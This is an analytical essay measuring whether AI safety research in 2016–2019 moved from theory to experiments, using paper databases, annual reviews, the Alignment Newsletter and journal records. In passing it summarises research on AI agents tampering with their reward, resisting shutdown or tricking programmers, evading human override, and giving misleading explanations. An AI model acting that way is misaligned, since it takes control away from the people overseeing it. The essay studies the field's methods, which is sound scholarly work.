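Riedel and Deibel give exact counts in their text only for these two years and show 2016 to 2018 in a chart. They could not explain the fall in 2020, which did not affect papers on strategy and policy. The pandemic may have contributed, and so may delays in finding new papers, since a review article can't cite later work. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

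The 2019 figure is provisional for the same reason. The dates are also a problem, because Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, was available by 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper. A count for 2016–2019 therefore leaves out some theoretical work that was already available.

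The 17 organisations do not include Mila, Percy Liang's group at Stanford, or Google Brain, which had one of the three company safety teams. Their papers could enter the database only through the less complete search of other sources, so the database probably makes the field look a little less experimental than it was.

### What "technical" includes

Riedel and Deibel divided the papers into "technical safety", on the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety", on forecasting, governance and other strategy research. The technical class includes robustness and verification, but also agent foundations, decision theory, logical uncertainty and philosophy about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. A theorem about ideal agents and a test of an image classifier both count as technical, so the total of 73 papers doesn't show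 how many were theoretical or empirical.

Finding the split between theoretical and empirical research would require sorting the papers again, and a small labelled sample gives an idea of the result. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tests language models on sorting tasks usually given to human research assistants. One test uses Riedel and Deibel's collection, including papers they had considered and rejected. Given 50 labelled examples, the model must classify each of 1,639 other items by whether it is research on the safety of transformative AI.

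Of the 50 examples, 28 (56%) are safety research. Riedel and Deibel had accepted about 930 of the 1,689 items in the test (55%), so the examples look reasonably representative in their share of safety research. Thirteen of the 28 date from 2016 to 2019, and nine of those are technical. The next table sorts the nine by the main result described in their abstracts.

| | Theoretical papers | Empirical papers | Theoretical blog posts | Empirical blog posts |
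|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Both theoretical papers are about the goals of an idealized agent. One proposes a way to remove an agent's motive to tamper with its own reward signal, and the other suggests giving an AI a backup goal in case its main goal is badly specified. The empirical paper from 2018 tests a method that lets a human teacher override a learning agent before it does something unwanted.

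One of the 2019 papers, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, returns to the problem of the robot and the vase and compares several penalties for side effects on small grids. It counts as empirical here, but a critic who regards toy environments as illustrations of theory would classify it as theoretical, raising the theory count from two of the five papers to three.

The other 2019 paper is about an open tournament to predict how people choose between simple gambles and similar options. Stuart Russell was one of its 12 authors. The paper is clearly empirical but only remotely connected to catastrophe.

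The theoretical share of the five papers is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%. The sample is far too small to show which kind of research was more common, and it can't show a trend.

The four blog posts are all conceptual arguments from the Alignment Forum, and including them raises theory's share from two of five items to six of nine. Two are by Rohin Shah, then a student at CHAI. In one, Shah argues that certain theorems about rational choice do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals, though people often cite them as a reason to expect this. CHAI's core papers are 71% empirical if toy environments count as experiments, but its members also published theory in blog posts, which a list of papers leaves out.

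The effect on the whole field could be large. If Riedel and Deibel's totals with blog posts cover all sources, 33 of the 125 technical items from 2019 were posts. Suppose that all 33 were theoretical, and that theory had 40% of the 92 formal papers, or about 37. Theory's share would then be

(37 + 33) / 125 = 56%.

The 56% figure is not a good estimate of effort, because a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and Riedel and Deibel called their selection of posts haphazard. Still, it shows that leaving out posts makes the field look more experimental. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

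### What a full recoding would need

A larger sample has to be random. An earlier set of 50 examples for the same test was not random, since all but one of the titles begin with A, D, E, G or H. Six of its seven formal technical papers from 2016 to 2019 are empirical. Three of those six have titles that begin with "Adversarial", and research on adversarial attacks is mostly experimental. Taking only the first papers in an alphabetical list would bias a sample in the same way.

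That earlier set also shows how varied the technical class is. It includes an experiment in which people taught simulated robots by choosing between video clips, a planning method for self-driving cars, and a test of whether a robot works better with a person if it predicts the person's next goal. The one theoretical paper gives guidelines for containing a dangerous program.

The full exercise would start with the released spreadsheet, using its tags to select technical papers from safety organisations in 2016–2019 and exclude blog posts. Two people should then independently sort the papers by main result, with a separate category for toy environments, and report how often they disagreed. They need a rule in advance for papers that contain both a theorem and an experiment, as many of CHAI's do.

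If the list has about 200 such papers, a random sample of 65 would be enough to estimate the share that is theoretical to within about 10 percentage points. The same precision for 2019 alone would require reading 42 of that year's 73 papers, so a coder who wanted yearly figures might as well read them all. Even recoding every paper would leave out the results that MIRI kept private.

### Searching by keyword

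In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 that used particular words, so they did not have to judge each paper's motive as Riedel and Deibel did. Their count is broad because it includes any paper on a relevant subject, whatever its authors wanted to prevent.

They adjusted each search on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, which they called 90% purity, and then ran the same search on the other two. These are some of the searches:

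| Subject | What a paper had to contain |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", and "artificial intelligence" |
| Reward hacking | "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", and "AI" |
| Interruptibility | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", and "AI", and "risk" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and "artificial", and "ethics" |

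Juric and colleagues charted interpretability separately from reward hacking and interruptibility because it had so many more papers. Interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the field's growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. Juric and colleagues described reward hacking and interruptibility as more long-term subjects that received less attention, and suggested that some organisations might be keeping such work private.

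A purity of 90% means that about 900 of every 1,000 papers a search returns are relevant, but it doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search misses. If the search finds only half of them, the true number is 1,800. Juric and colleagues did not estimate how many papers each search missed, and the risk probably varies by subject. A paper on adversarial examples needed only one common phrase to match, whereas a paper on interruptibility needed three separate terms. A paper that used "interruptible" but never "interruptibility" might not match.

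The searches also omit much of the theoretical work. None of them is for decision theory or logical uncertainty, so a paper such as *Logical Induction* would be counted only if it happened to match another search, for example by containing the phrase "AI safety". Juric and colleagues tried to include verification but could not find a search that gave good enough results. The count therefore can't show that theory was scarce. The omissions probably don't reverse the finding about subjects, because the gap between the paper counts for interpretability and reward hacking is so wide.

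Many of the papers are well outside the narrow field. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers, 249. The keyword "fuzzy systems" appeared in 929 papers, "genetic algorithms" in 738 and "forecasting" in 1,289. The forecasting papers were presumably about predicting things like prices or demand, not the arrival of advanced AI.

Juric and colleagues did not sort papers into theory and experiments, but a literature with these subjects and journals must contain many tests of working systems. They still asked for more "concrete empirical work", including richer simulated environments and tests in the real world. They also doubted that interpretability would help much in the long run, since a system could give plausible but dangerously wrong explanations. A field can therefore have many experiments but too few of the kind that people worried about advanced AI would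 want.

Later figures suggest the broad field was much larger. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a page from a research-tracking project at CSET, estimates that 31,270 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, with the annual number growing by 313%. If growth was steady, about 4,000 of them appeared in 2019, more than forty times the 92 technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database. Even if only one in forty of those articles were experimental, the broad field would have had more experimental papers than the narrow field had papers of every kind.

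### Clusters and categories

Keyword searches find only the subjects that someone thought to search for. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) instead used a program to group texts by similarity, without preset categories. Its two largest sources were arXiv and the Alignment Forum, so it covered the informal writing that Juric and colleagues mostly missed.

The program produced five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes one as foundational theory and another as empirical work on aligning agents. These two clusters match the division between theory and experiments more closely than any list of subjects does, and a large shift from one to the other would be a sign that the field's methods had changed.

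But similar texts can report different kinds of results. "The Off-Switch Game" proves theorems about a robot and a person, and it shares much of its vocabulary with CHAI's experiments on robots and people. A program that groups texts by similarity could easily put them together. The size of a cluster is therefore only a rough guide to how many experiments the field ran.

Large automated collections can also contain errors that reading a few entries doesn't reveal. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the same project, the researchers were surprised by an apparent decline in preprints in recent years, then found it was spurious and corrected the data. The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) left out some relevant papers because of faults in its code. Such omissions are a serious risk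 in a study of neglected subjects, because they can make a subject look less researched than it is. The corrected version still found few or no company papers on multi-agent safety and two other subjects.

Human coding avoids some of these problems but covers fewer papers. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023. They began with 734 results from Scopus, kept 128 after screening and added 44 from those papers' bibliographies. Their categories included "theory proposals", which argue for a way of thinking about the problem, and "methodology-focused" papers, which develop a particular technique.

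They found that the balance between theory and methodology varied from year to year without a clear trend. This is some evidence against a general move from theory to experiments, but the categories don't quite match the distinction between the two. A new technique can be entirely mathematical, so some methodology papers are theoretical by the definitions used here.

Their selection also favoured discussion, because a paper had to try to define value alignment and discuss the difficulty of achieving it. An experiment that only tested a method would not qualify. They excluded anything that had not reached final publication, which rules out most of MIRI's technical reports. A single person coded the papers. The review could probably show a large change in academic writing about value alignment, but not a change in what the safety organisations were doing.

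### Sorting papers with language models

Language models now make it easier to repeat these counts on a much larger scale. In 2026 one project used a model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, including only nine of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019.

Nine papers is a tenth of Riedel and Deibel's figure for the same year, mainly because most safety papers appeared outside these conferences. The choice of conferences also affects the mix of theoretical and empirical work. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers were on agent foundations, compared with 657 on interpretability, and MIRI seldom published at these conferences. Such a count is good for measuring how far safety research had entered mainstream machine learning, but it is a poor way to compare theory with experiments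 in the narrow safety field.

Another recent database began with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. A model then selected which to read and include. The database's coverage starts in 2020, and its citation-based method will favour the subjects of the original 350 papers.

For 2016–2019 it would be better to give a model Riedel and Deibel's technical papers and ask for the main result of each. People would still have to code a random sample to measure the model's errors. Let p be the true theoretical share, s the fraction of theoretical papers that the model labels correctly, and f the fraction of empirical papers that it wrongly labels theoretical. The share that the model reports is

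q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the model labels 40% of the papers as theoretical, and the human sample shows that it gives that label to 90% of theoretical papers and 20% of the others. The true share is then (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 29%. Errors of this size are plausible for papers that present a formal model and then test it on a small grid, because the abstract may not make clear which part is the main result. Ten of the 50 labelled examples have no abstract, only a title and publication details, so the model would need the paper itself for perhaps a fifth of the database.

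## Annual reviews and the Alignment Newsletter

A count of papers gives every experiment equal weight, but someone has to read a paper to tell whether its experiment answers the question it was meant to test. In 2019 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents that had learned in a few environments would avoid catastrophes in new ones. A reviewer who read the field's papers every year to advise donors noticed that the hazard, lava, was the same in training and in the tests. The agents had also lost only one point for touching lava during training, so perhaps they ran into it because their training had barely discouraged it.

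The reviewer began in 2016 after finding that nobody had compared the charities working on AI risk. Each edition compared the organisations' research that year with their spending, much as a securities analyst would. The first covered 14 organisations, with one short paragraph on OpenAI and no entry for DeepMind. In 2018 the reviewer added several groups and read more widely. By 2019 the review covered 21 organisations, including DeepMind, Ought and three funders.

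The reviewer disclosed several preferences that affect any count. He or she gave papers more weight than blog posts and outreach, mainly because papers are easier to measure, and preferred work that nobody would have done without a concern for safety. The second preference favours theory, because machine learning researchers might well run a robustness experiment for their own reasons but would be unlikely to write a paper on agent foundations. The reviewer also treated mathematics as a sign of quality, although he or she was not an expert and generally did not check the proofs.

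The reviewer had also been an intern at MIRI in its early days and had donated to it for years. In 2016 the reviewer chose to donate mainly to MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more going to MIRI. In 2019 the choices included CHAI and Ought but not MIRI. The reviewer left MIRI out because of its secrecy, not because of a shift from theory to experiments, and still called its earlier work groundbreaking.

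### Tags and methods in 2019

The reviewer tagged each work in the 2019 edition by topic. The 93 tagged entries cover 92 works, because one list of open problems appears twice. The most common tags are Forecasting, with 13 works, and Politics, with nine. Only 21 works have one of the six clearly technical tags. The rest include introductions for newcomers, philosophy, and papers on asteroids and animal feed.

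The tag "CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for CHAI's assistance games. The tag "amplification" refers to Paul Christiano's proposal for training very capable systems in repeated steps. In each step, a person or machine breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers, then a faster system learns to produce the same result directly.

The next table sorts the 21 works by their main result, relying largely on the reviewer's descriptions.

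| Tag | Theoretical | Toy environment or small simulation | Larger simulations, trained networks or people | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML_safety | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AI_Theory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIRL | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Amplification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent Foundations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL (reinforcement learning) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

(The work in the last column is a report on a workshop.)

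Someone classifying the works by tag would probably count AI_Theory and Agent Foundations as theory and everything else as experiments. By that count, six of the 21 works (29%) are theory. Classified by main result, 10 of 20 (50%) are theory.

One of the papers behind this difference is Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, which the reviewer tagged ML_safety. It is about traps, which are actions that do irreversible damage. A learning agent usually learns by trial and error, but it can't safely learn to avoid traps that way. Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to a human adviser, who avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action. By watching the adviser, the agent can learn which actions are safe.

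The paper's main result is Kosoy's proof that the agent's regret stays within a bound even when the environment contains traps. Regret is the difference between what the best possible behaviour would have earned and what the agent earns. The proof assumes that the adviser can always step in, and the reviewer pointed out that it offers no protection against an agent that tries to prevent this. The paper is about machine learning and safety, so the tag is reasonable, but its method is as theoretical as anything in MIRI's agenda.

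The opposite mistake, counting an experiment as theory, is also possible. The reviewer gave the tag Ethical_Theory to an experimental paper by Mayank Agrawal and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict a very large set of people's answers to moral dilemmas about car accidents, then used its predictions to test simple rules, such as that people put humans before animals.

The empirical cluster that Kirchner and colleagues found has the same weakness. Leech and colleagues give assistance games as a typical topic in that cluster, but the paper that introduced those games mainly presents a formal model. They also place interpretability, which is mostly experimental, in a separate cluster on "tool alignment".

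### Papers that are hard to place

Ryan Carey's 2019 paper on quantilization contains both proofs and experiments. Quantilization starts from behaviour that is fairly safe, such as imitating people, and chooses at random among the highest-scoring fraction of the actions that this behaviour might produce. Suppose the imitator causes a disaster 1% of the time, and the agent chooses from the top fifth of its actions. Even if every disaster lies in that fifth, the risk is at most

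0.01 / 0.2 = 5%.

Rohin Shah noted in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that nobody can safely repeat quantilization. A second use raises the limit to 25%, and a third raises it to 125%, which is no limit at all. Carey proved some further results about the method, then tested whether it helped agents whose score was an imperfect measure of what their designers wanted. It mostly helped, though it sometimes did worse than plain imitation. The paper counts as empirical because its tests answer the question in its title, how useful quantilization is.

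*Conservative Agency*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is a harder case. It returns to the problem of the robot and the vase, but measures side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty for an action grows with

the average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

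Turner and colleagues chose the goals at random and did not include the one the designer cared about. Permanently breaking something is likely to change the agent's prospects for at least some of these goals, but the reviewer was still surprised that the method worked on small grids. Random goals might easily have failed to protect the right things, so the researchers learned something from running the program that they had not learned from the formula alone. That is a good reason to count the paper as an experiment, though nobody knows whether random goals would protect anything outside a grid.

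Four other papers could reasonably be classified either way. Two of the theoretical papers use a small grid to illustrate their arguments, and counting them as experiments would lower theory's share to 40%. Two of the small simulations mainly demonstrate an idea, and counting those as theory would raise it to 60%. Counting all five papers in the toy column as theory would raise it to 75%.

Theory's share also depends on which tags count as theory. Adding the four works on decision theory and Agrawal's paper would give theory 14 of 25 works, or 56%. The edition also has seven overviews of the field, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If these count as conceptual arguments, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does, theory has 21 of 32, or 66%.

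### Experiments without an entry

The 2019 review probably understates how many experiments the field was running. Ought, for example, spent the year paying people to answer questions in small pieces. It had moved from having them produce answers to having them check existing ones, apparently because producing answers took far too many pieces. But Ought's two entries in the review both list ideas for research projects rather than report experiments.

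OpenAI has four entries, on regulation, how AI might go wrong, the alignment problem in general, and why the field needs social scientists. None has a technical tag, even though some of OpenAI's safety researchers trained and tested neural networks. If the sample had included five experimental papers from OpenAI, theory's share would have been 40% instead of 50%.

Surprisingly, three of DeepMind's four papers with technical tags are theoretical. All three use causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe, what it can affect and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers can use these diagrams to work out whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward. In one of the papers, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter considered an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to change that function, because the change would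 not affect how it scores the plan.

These papers are weak evidence against counting all company research as experimental, as the earlier estimates did. The evidence is weak because a reviewer looking for work on long-term safety would naturally pick the more theoretical part of DeepMind's output. But if even a quarter of the companies' safety research was theoretical, the spending figures understate theory by several million dollars at the upper end of the range.

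The reviewer's opinions don't suggest a strong preference for either method in 2019. The reviewer commented "excellent paper" on nine works, five of which have technical tags. Of these five, two are theoretical, two use toy environments, and the other is Carey's. But in 2016, all five works the reviewer chose as the year's most valuable were theoretical by the definitions used here, including *Logical Induction* and *Concrete Problems*.

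### The same count for 2016

The 2016 edition has no tags, but it discusses 19 technical works. The next table sorts them the same way and credits each to the organisation under which the reviewer discussed it.

| | Theoretical works in 2016 | Theoretical works in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 9 of 9 | 2 of 2 |
| FHI | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| CHAI | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Everyone else | 3 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
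| Total | 17 of 19 (89%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The two exceptions in 2016 are a study of how a robot car can learn about a human driver by acting and watching how the driver responds, and Owain Evans's paper on ignorant and inconsistent agents. Evans and his colleagues surveyed people to see whether their formal model matched people's intuitions, but a stricter reader might call that paper theoretical too.

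MIRI's secrecy explains part of the fall in theory's share, since MIRI went from nearly half of the sample to a tenth. But without MIRI, theory's share still falls from 80% to 44%. The wider coverage doesn't explain the fall, because the newly covered groups were fairly theoretical. Among MIRI, FHI and CHAI alone, theory's share falls further, from 14 of 16 works to three of ten.

Much of this was a shift from proofs to toy environments such as small gridworlds. If toy environments count as theory, theory's share fell only from 89% to 75%, and a few different choices by the reviewer could account for that.

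The 2016 figure is also too high. The reviewer had read more than 26 papers that FLI's grants supported, but ran out of time and discussed few of them individually. The bibliography lists at least three experiments that the text leaves out, two on robots that describe their own journeys and one on robots that infer a person's goal. Adding those three lowers theory's share to 77%. This correction lowers the share too much, because it doesn't add the theoretical papers that the text also leaves out. Even so, 77% is well above the 50% for 2019.

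### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, who was reading much of the same literature every week, had been emailing summaries of new work to colleagues at CHAI and made them public in April 2018. In *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2018) described a weekly publication on recent work relevant to AI alignment and linked to a spreadsheet of all its summaries. A year later, Shah suggested that readers think of the spreadsheet as the main product and the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. By then each issue took Shah about 15 hours, and Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks were writing some of the summaries.

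The spreadsheet gives each item a category and usually a summary, often with an opinion from someone who did not do the work. Shah thought the opinions mattered because researchers naturally present their own results favourably. The summaries are more useful for sorting papers by method. Shah tried to make them more informative than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion together, so a coder could probably classify most items without opening the papers. The categories are less useful because they are based on subject, like the annual reviewer's tags.

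Any count of the items has to allow for the spreadsheet having nothing from before 2018, which leaves only the last two years of the period. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* lists issue 173, from July 2022, so much of the full spreadsheet is too late to use. Shah also often skipped good work on agent foundations because it was hard to understand, which makes the field look more experimental than it was. The annual reviewer's preference for work that nobody else would do has the opposite effect.

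The size of this effect depends on how much of each kind of work the spreadsheet includes. If it includes a fraction a of the theoretical work and a fraction b of the experimental work, and theory makes up a share q of its items, then theory's true share is

p = (q / a) / [q / a + (1 − q) / b].

For example, suppose 40% of the items in the spreadsheet are theoretical, and the spreadsheet includes half of all theoretical work but 80% of empirical work. The true theoretical share is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.75), or about 52%.

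Nobody has measured a and b. Checking the spreadsheet against Riedel and Deibel's database would overstate the newsletter's coverage, because the two overlap by design. Riedel and Deibel collected references from reviews of the field, and Shah believed that an app built on their database contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date. Checking it against the organisations' own publication lists would be a fairer test.

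Trends within the spreadsheet are doubtful as well. By April 2019, Arxiv Sanity, the search tool Shah had relied on for academic papers, was hardly working, and the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, had greatly increased the number of posts to cover. The posts were mostly conceptual and the academic papers more often reported experiments, so the field could seem to become more theoretical only because Shah was finding fewer papers. Shah also expected to keep adding links to the spreadsheet after there was no longer time to summarise everything. The theoretical share of later issues could therefore depend on whether all items are counted or only the summarised ones.

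### Shah's review of 2018 and 2019

For *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300, most of which the newsletter had already summarised. The review is therefore not independent of the newsletter as evidence, although its selection is different. It concentrates on articles that offer some conceptual insight, and omits or only briefly mentions papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure. Shah thought such papers were important, but that there was little to say about them in a yearly review except that the score had improved.

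That choice removes experiments but hardly any theory, since a proof seldom improves a score. The rule is sensible for a readable review, but it makes the list of links unsuitable for measuring how much experimental work the field did.

The gaps in Shah's knowledge have a similar effect. The review barely covers interpretability, adversarial examples, estimates of a model's uncertainty, or assured autonomy (guaranteeing that self-directed machines behave safely). Shah recommended a single paper as a place to start on recent progress in interpretability, and picked out a few developments from the "huge mountains of work" on adversarial examples. One was a finding that image classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the right label. In that case the classifier is doing what its training rewarded, and the fault lies in the task people set.

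Shah did not follow decision theory closely either, but in this case he listed at least nine posts or groups of posts without summarising them. Counting links would make decision theory look much more active than interpretability, but the count of conference papers since 2019 suggests the reverse.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such gaps can matter. Suppose 200 of the linked articles are technical, and 120 of those, or 60%, are theoretical. If the review missed 100 experimental papers on interpretability and adversarial examples, theory's share in a broad count that included them all would be 120 of 300, or 40%. A narrow count would include fewer of the missing papers, because many people who studied adversarial examples were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. If only 20 of the 100 belonged in it, theory's share would be 120 of 220, or 55%.

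## Where the papers appeared and how often they were cited

In 2018, AI safety work on the Alignment Forum consisted mostly of conceptual arguments, while the work presented at large machine learning conferences was mostly experimental. People who followed the field's own websites and reports may therefore have thought theory was more dominant than it was.

Some researchers running experiments at the time thought theory had dominated. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, wrote that most technical safety research so far had been theoretical, and described a "recent shift towards empirical testing". They were introducing DeepMind's gridworlds, so they had some reason to present experiments as new, but their description fits the annual review for 2016, in which 17 of 19 technical works were theoretical. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision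 to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", but this is weaker evidence because it seems to cover public debate as well as research.

### Reports, workshops and conferences

MIRI published much of its early theory as technical reports on its own website, and some of it appeared at small workshops. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues, came out as a report in 2014 and was presented at a workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015. The paper tries several ways of writing a goal for an agent that would neither resist being shut down nor trick its programmers into pressing its shutdown button, but none meets all the requirements it sets.

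Some theory papers were too long for the big conferences. *Logical Induction* (2016) ran to more than 100 pages, while a leading machine learning conference allowed about eight. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers without peer review, and revised it until December 2020. A much shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at a small conference on reasoning about knowledge.

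Experiments with neural networks suited the large conferences better. The best known is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented at NeurIPS in 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the aim as removing the need for people to write goals by hand, since a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. A person instead watches two short clips of an agent and says which is better. A network learns to predict a reward for each moment, and if R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

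e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit the person's choices, while the agent learns to maximize predicted reward.

The table compares this paper with nine others, five of them usually associated with theory and four with machine learning.

| Paper | First public | Peer-reviewed venue | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2014 | Workshop, 2015 | Theoretical |
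| *Logical Induction* | 2016 | Small conference, 2017 (short version) | Theoretical |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 2016 | IJCAI, a leading AI conference, 2017 | Theoretical |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | 2017 | None | Theoretical |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | 2017 | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Theoretical |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | None | Theoretical (a research agenda) |
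| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 2017 | NeurIPS, 2017 | Empirical |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | 2017 | NeurIPS, 2017 | Empirical (toy environment) |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | 2017 | None | Empirical (toy environment) |
| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | 2019 | NeurIPS, 2019 | Empirical |

Three of the four empirical papers appeared at a leading AI or machine learning conference, but only one of the six theoretical papers did. These ten well-known papers are not a fair sample, though, and a different choice would change the proportions. CHAI's paper introducing assistance games, which is mainly theoretical, appeared at NeurIPS.

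Peer review doesn't separate the two kinds of work either. *Concrete Problems* (Amodei and colleagues) and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) appeared only as preprints. Four of the five papers in the first half of the table passed some form of peer review, compared with three of the five in the second half. A count limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss two of the best-known calls for experiments and a good deal of theory.

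In the much broader literature that Juric and colleagues searched, 48% of the documents were conference papers and 40% were journal articles. They warned that a considerable amount of interesting safety research existed only as preprints, blog posts or comments under blog posts. They thought this made ideas harder to share and researchers more likely to repeat each other's work unknowingly.

### Two papers on decision theory

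Philosophy journals were the obvious place to publish MIRI's work on decision theory, which asks what an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Two papers defended the same theory, but only one was published in a philosophy journal.

Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* in October 2017 and revised it the following May. By early 2019 a philosophy journal had rejected it. One of the referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, does not normally publish his reports but made an exception with *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support among academics.

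One of Schwarz's examples has two transparent boxes. The left box contains $1,000. A demon who is very good at predicting people has put $1m in the right box if it expected the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the participant to take both. Causal decision theory, one of the two leading academic theories, judges an option by what it would cause. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000, and the theory recommends it. But if the demon is right 99% of the time, people who follow the two policies leave with these average amounts:

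- right box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function. An accurate prediction of that choice depends on the same function, so the agent should choose the output that would give the best result overall, including through the prediction. Under this theory, the agent takes only the right box, even when it can see money in both.

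Schwarz thought functional decision theory was wrong. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. The theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz thought this was absurd, since the blackmail has already happened. But he admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises, and said he was rarely convinced by the papers he read in journals anyway.

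His reasons for not accepting the paper were different. He thought it made a significant point but fell short on clarity, coherent argument and its treatment of earlier work. Its argument switched between what would happen if the agent took an action and what would happen if the theory recommended it, which can be different. For example, refusing blackmail looks good under the theory mainly because agents who would refuse probably won't be blackmailed, and so will have nothing to refuse.

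Schwarz also asked how an agent could suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. That is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could conclude both that the right box would be full and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had described this as the main open question for their theory.

Schwarz also objected to the claim that functional decision theory "outperforms" its rivals. If two people face boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both gets $1,000 more. The theory does better in this example only if the comparison includes how the agent's way of deciding affects the contents. Schwarz accepted this as a reasonable measure, but not as the only one. He complained that the paper left out similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and that many of its criticisms of rival theories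 were unoriginal or mistaken.

Schwarz had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. He denied that it was rejected because its authors were outside academia.

The annual reviewer thought Schwarz and another academic critic had mostly missed the point of the theory, but found them convincing when they argued that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they criticised. The reviewer suspected that MIRI's secrecy had made its isolation from academia worse. MIRI asked the reviewer to mention that a leading journal had just accepted its other paper on the subject.

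That paper was *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which Soares wrote with the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein. The title comes from an old puzzle in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. If the man decides to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is there and that he should stay in Damascus, but once he decides to stay, he has reason to leave. Under causal decision theory, the recommended choice therefore keeps changing. Under functional decision theory, the prediction and the choice depend on the same function, so the man should expect to meet Death whichever city he chooses, and should stay in Damascus to avoid the journey.

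MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which came out in May 2020, about three years after the first public version. An anonymised draft of the paper credits Gauthier and two other philosophers with related ideas and acknowledges that the theory creates new conceptual problems. Both were among the things Schwarz had wanted, or wanted more of, in the other paper. They may have helped the paper get accepted, but different referees could also have reached different decisions about either paper.

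The acceptance shows that a top journal would publish this kind of theory when its authors wrote for philosophers, but not that philosophers had come to agree with it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationality community (the online movement around Yudkowsky's writing) took the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists did not. Much of the discussion took place on blogs and forums, so journal citations would be a poor measure of how much attention the theory received.

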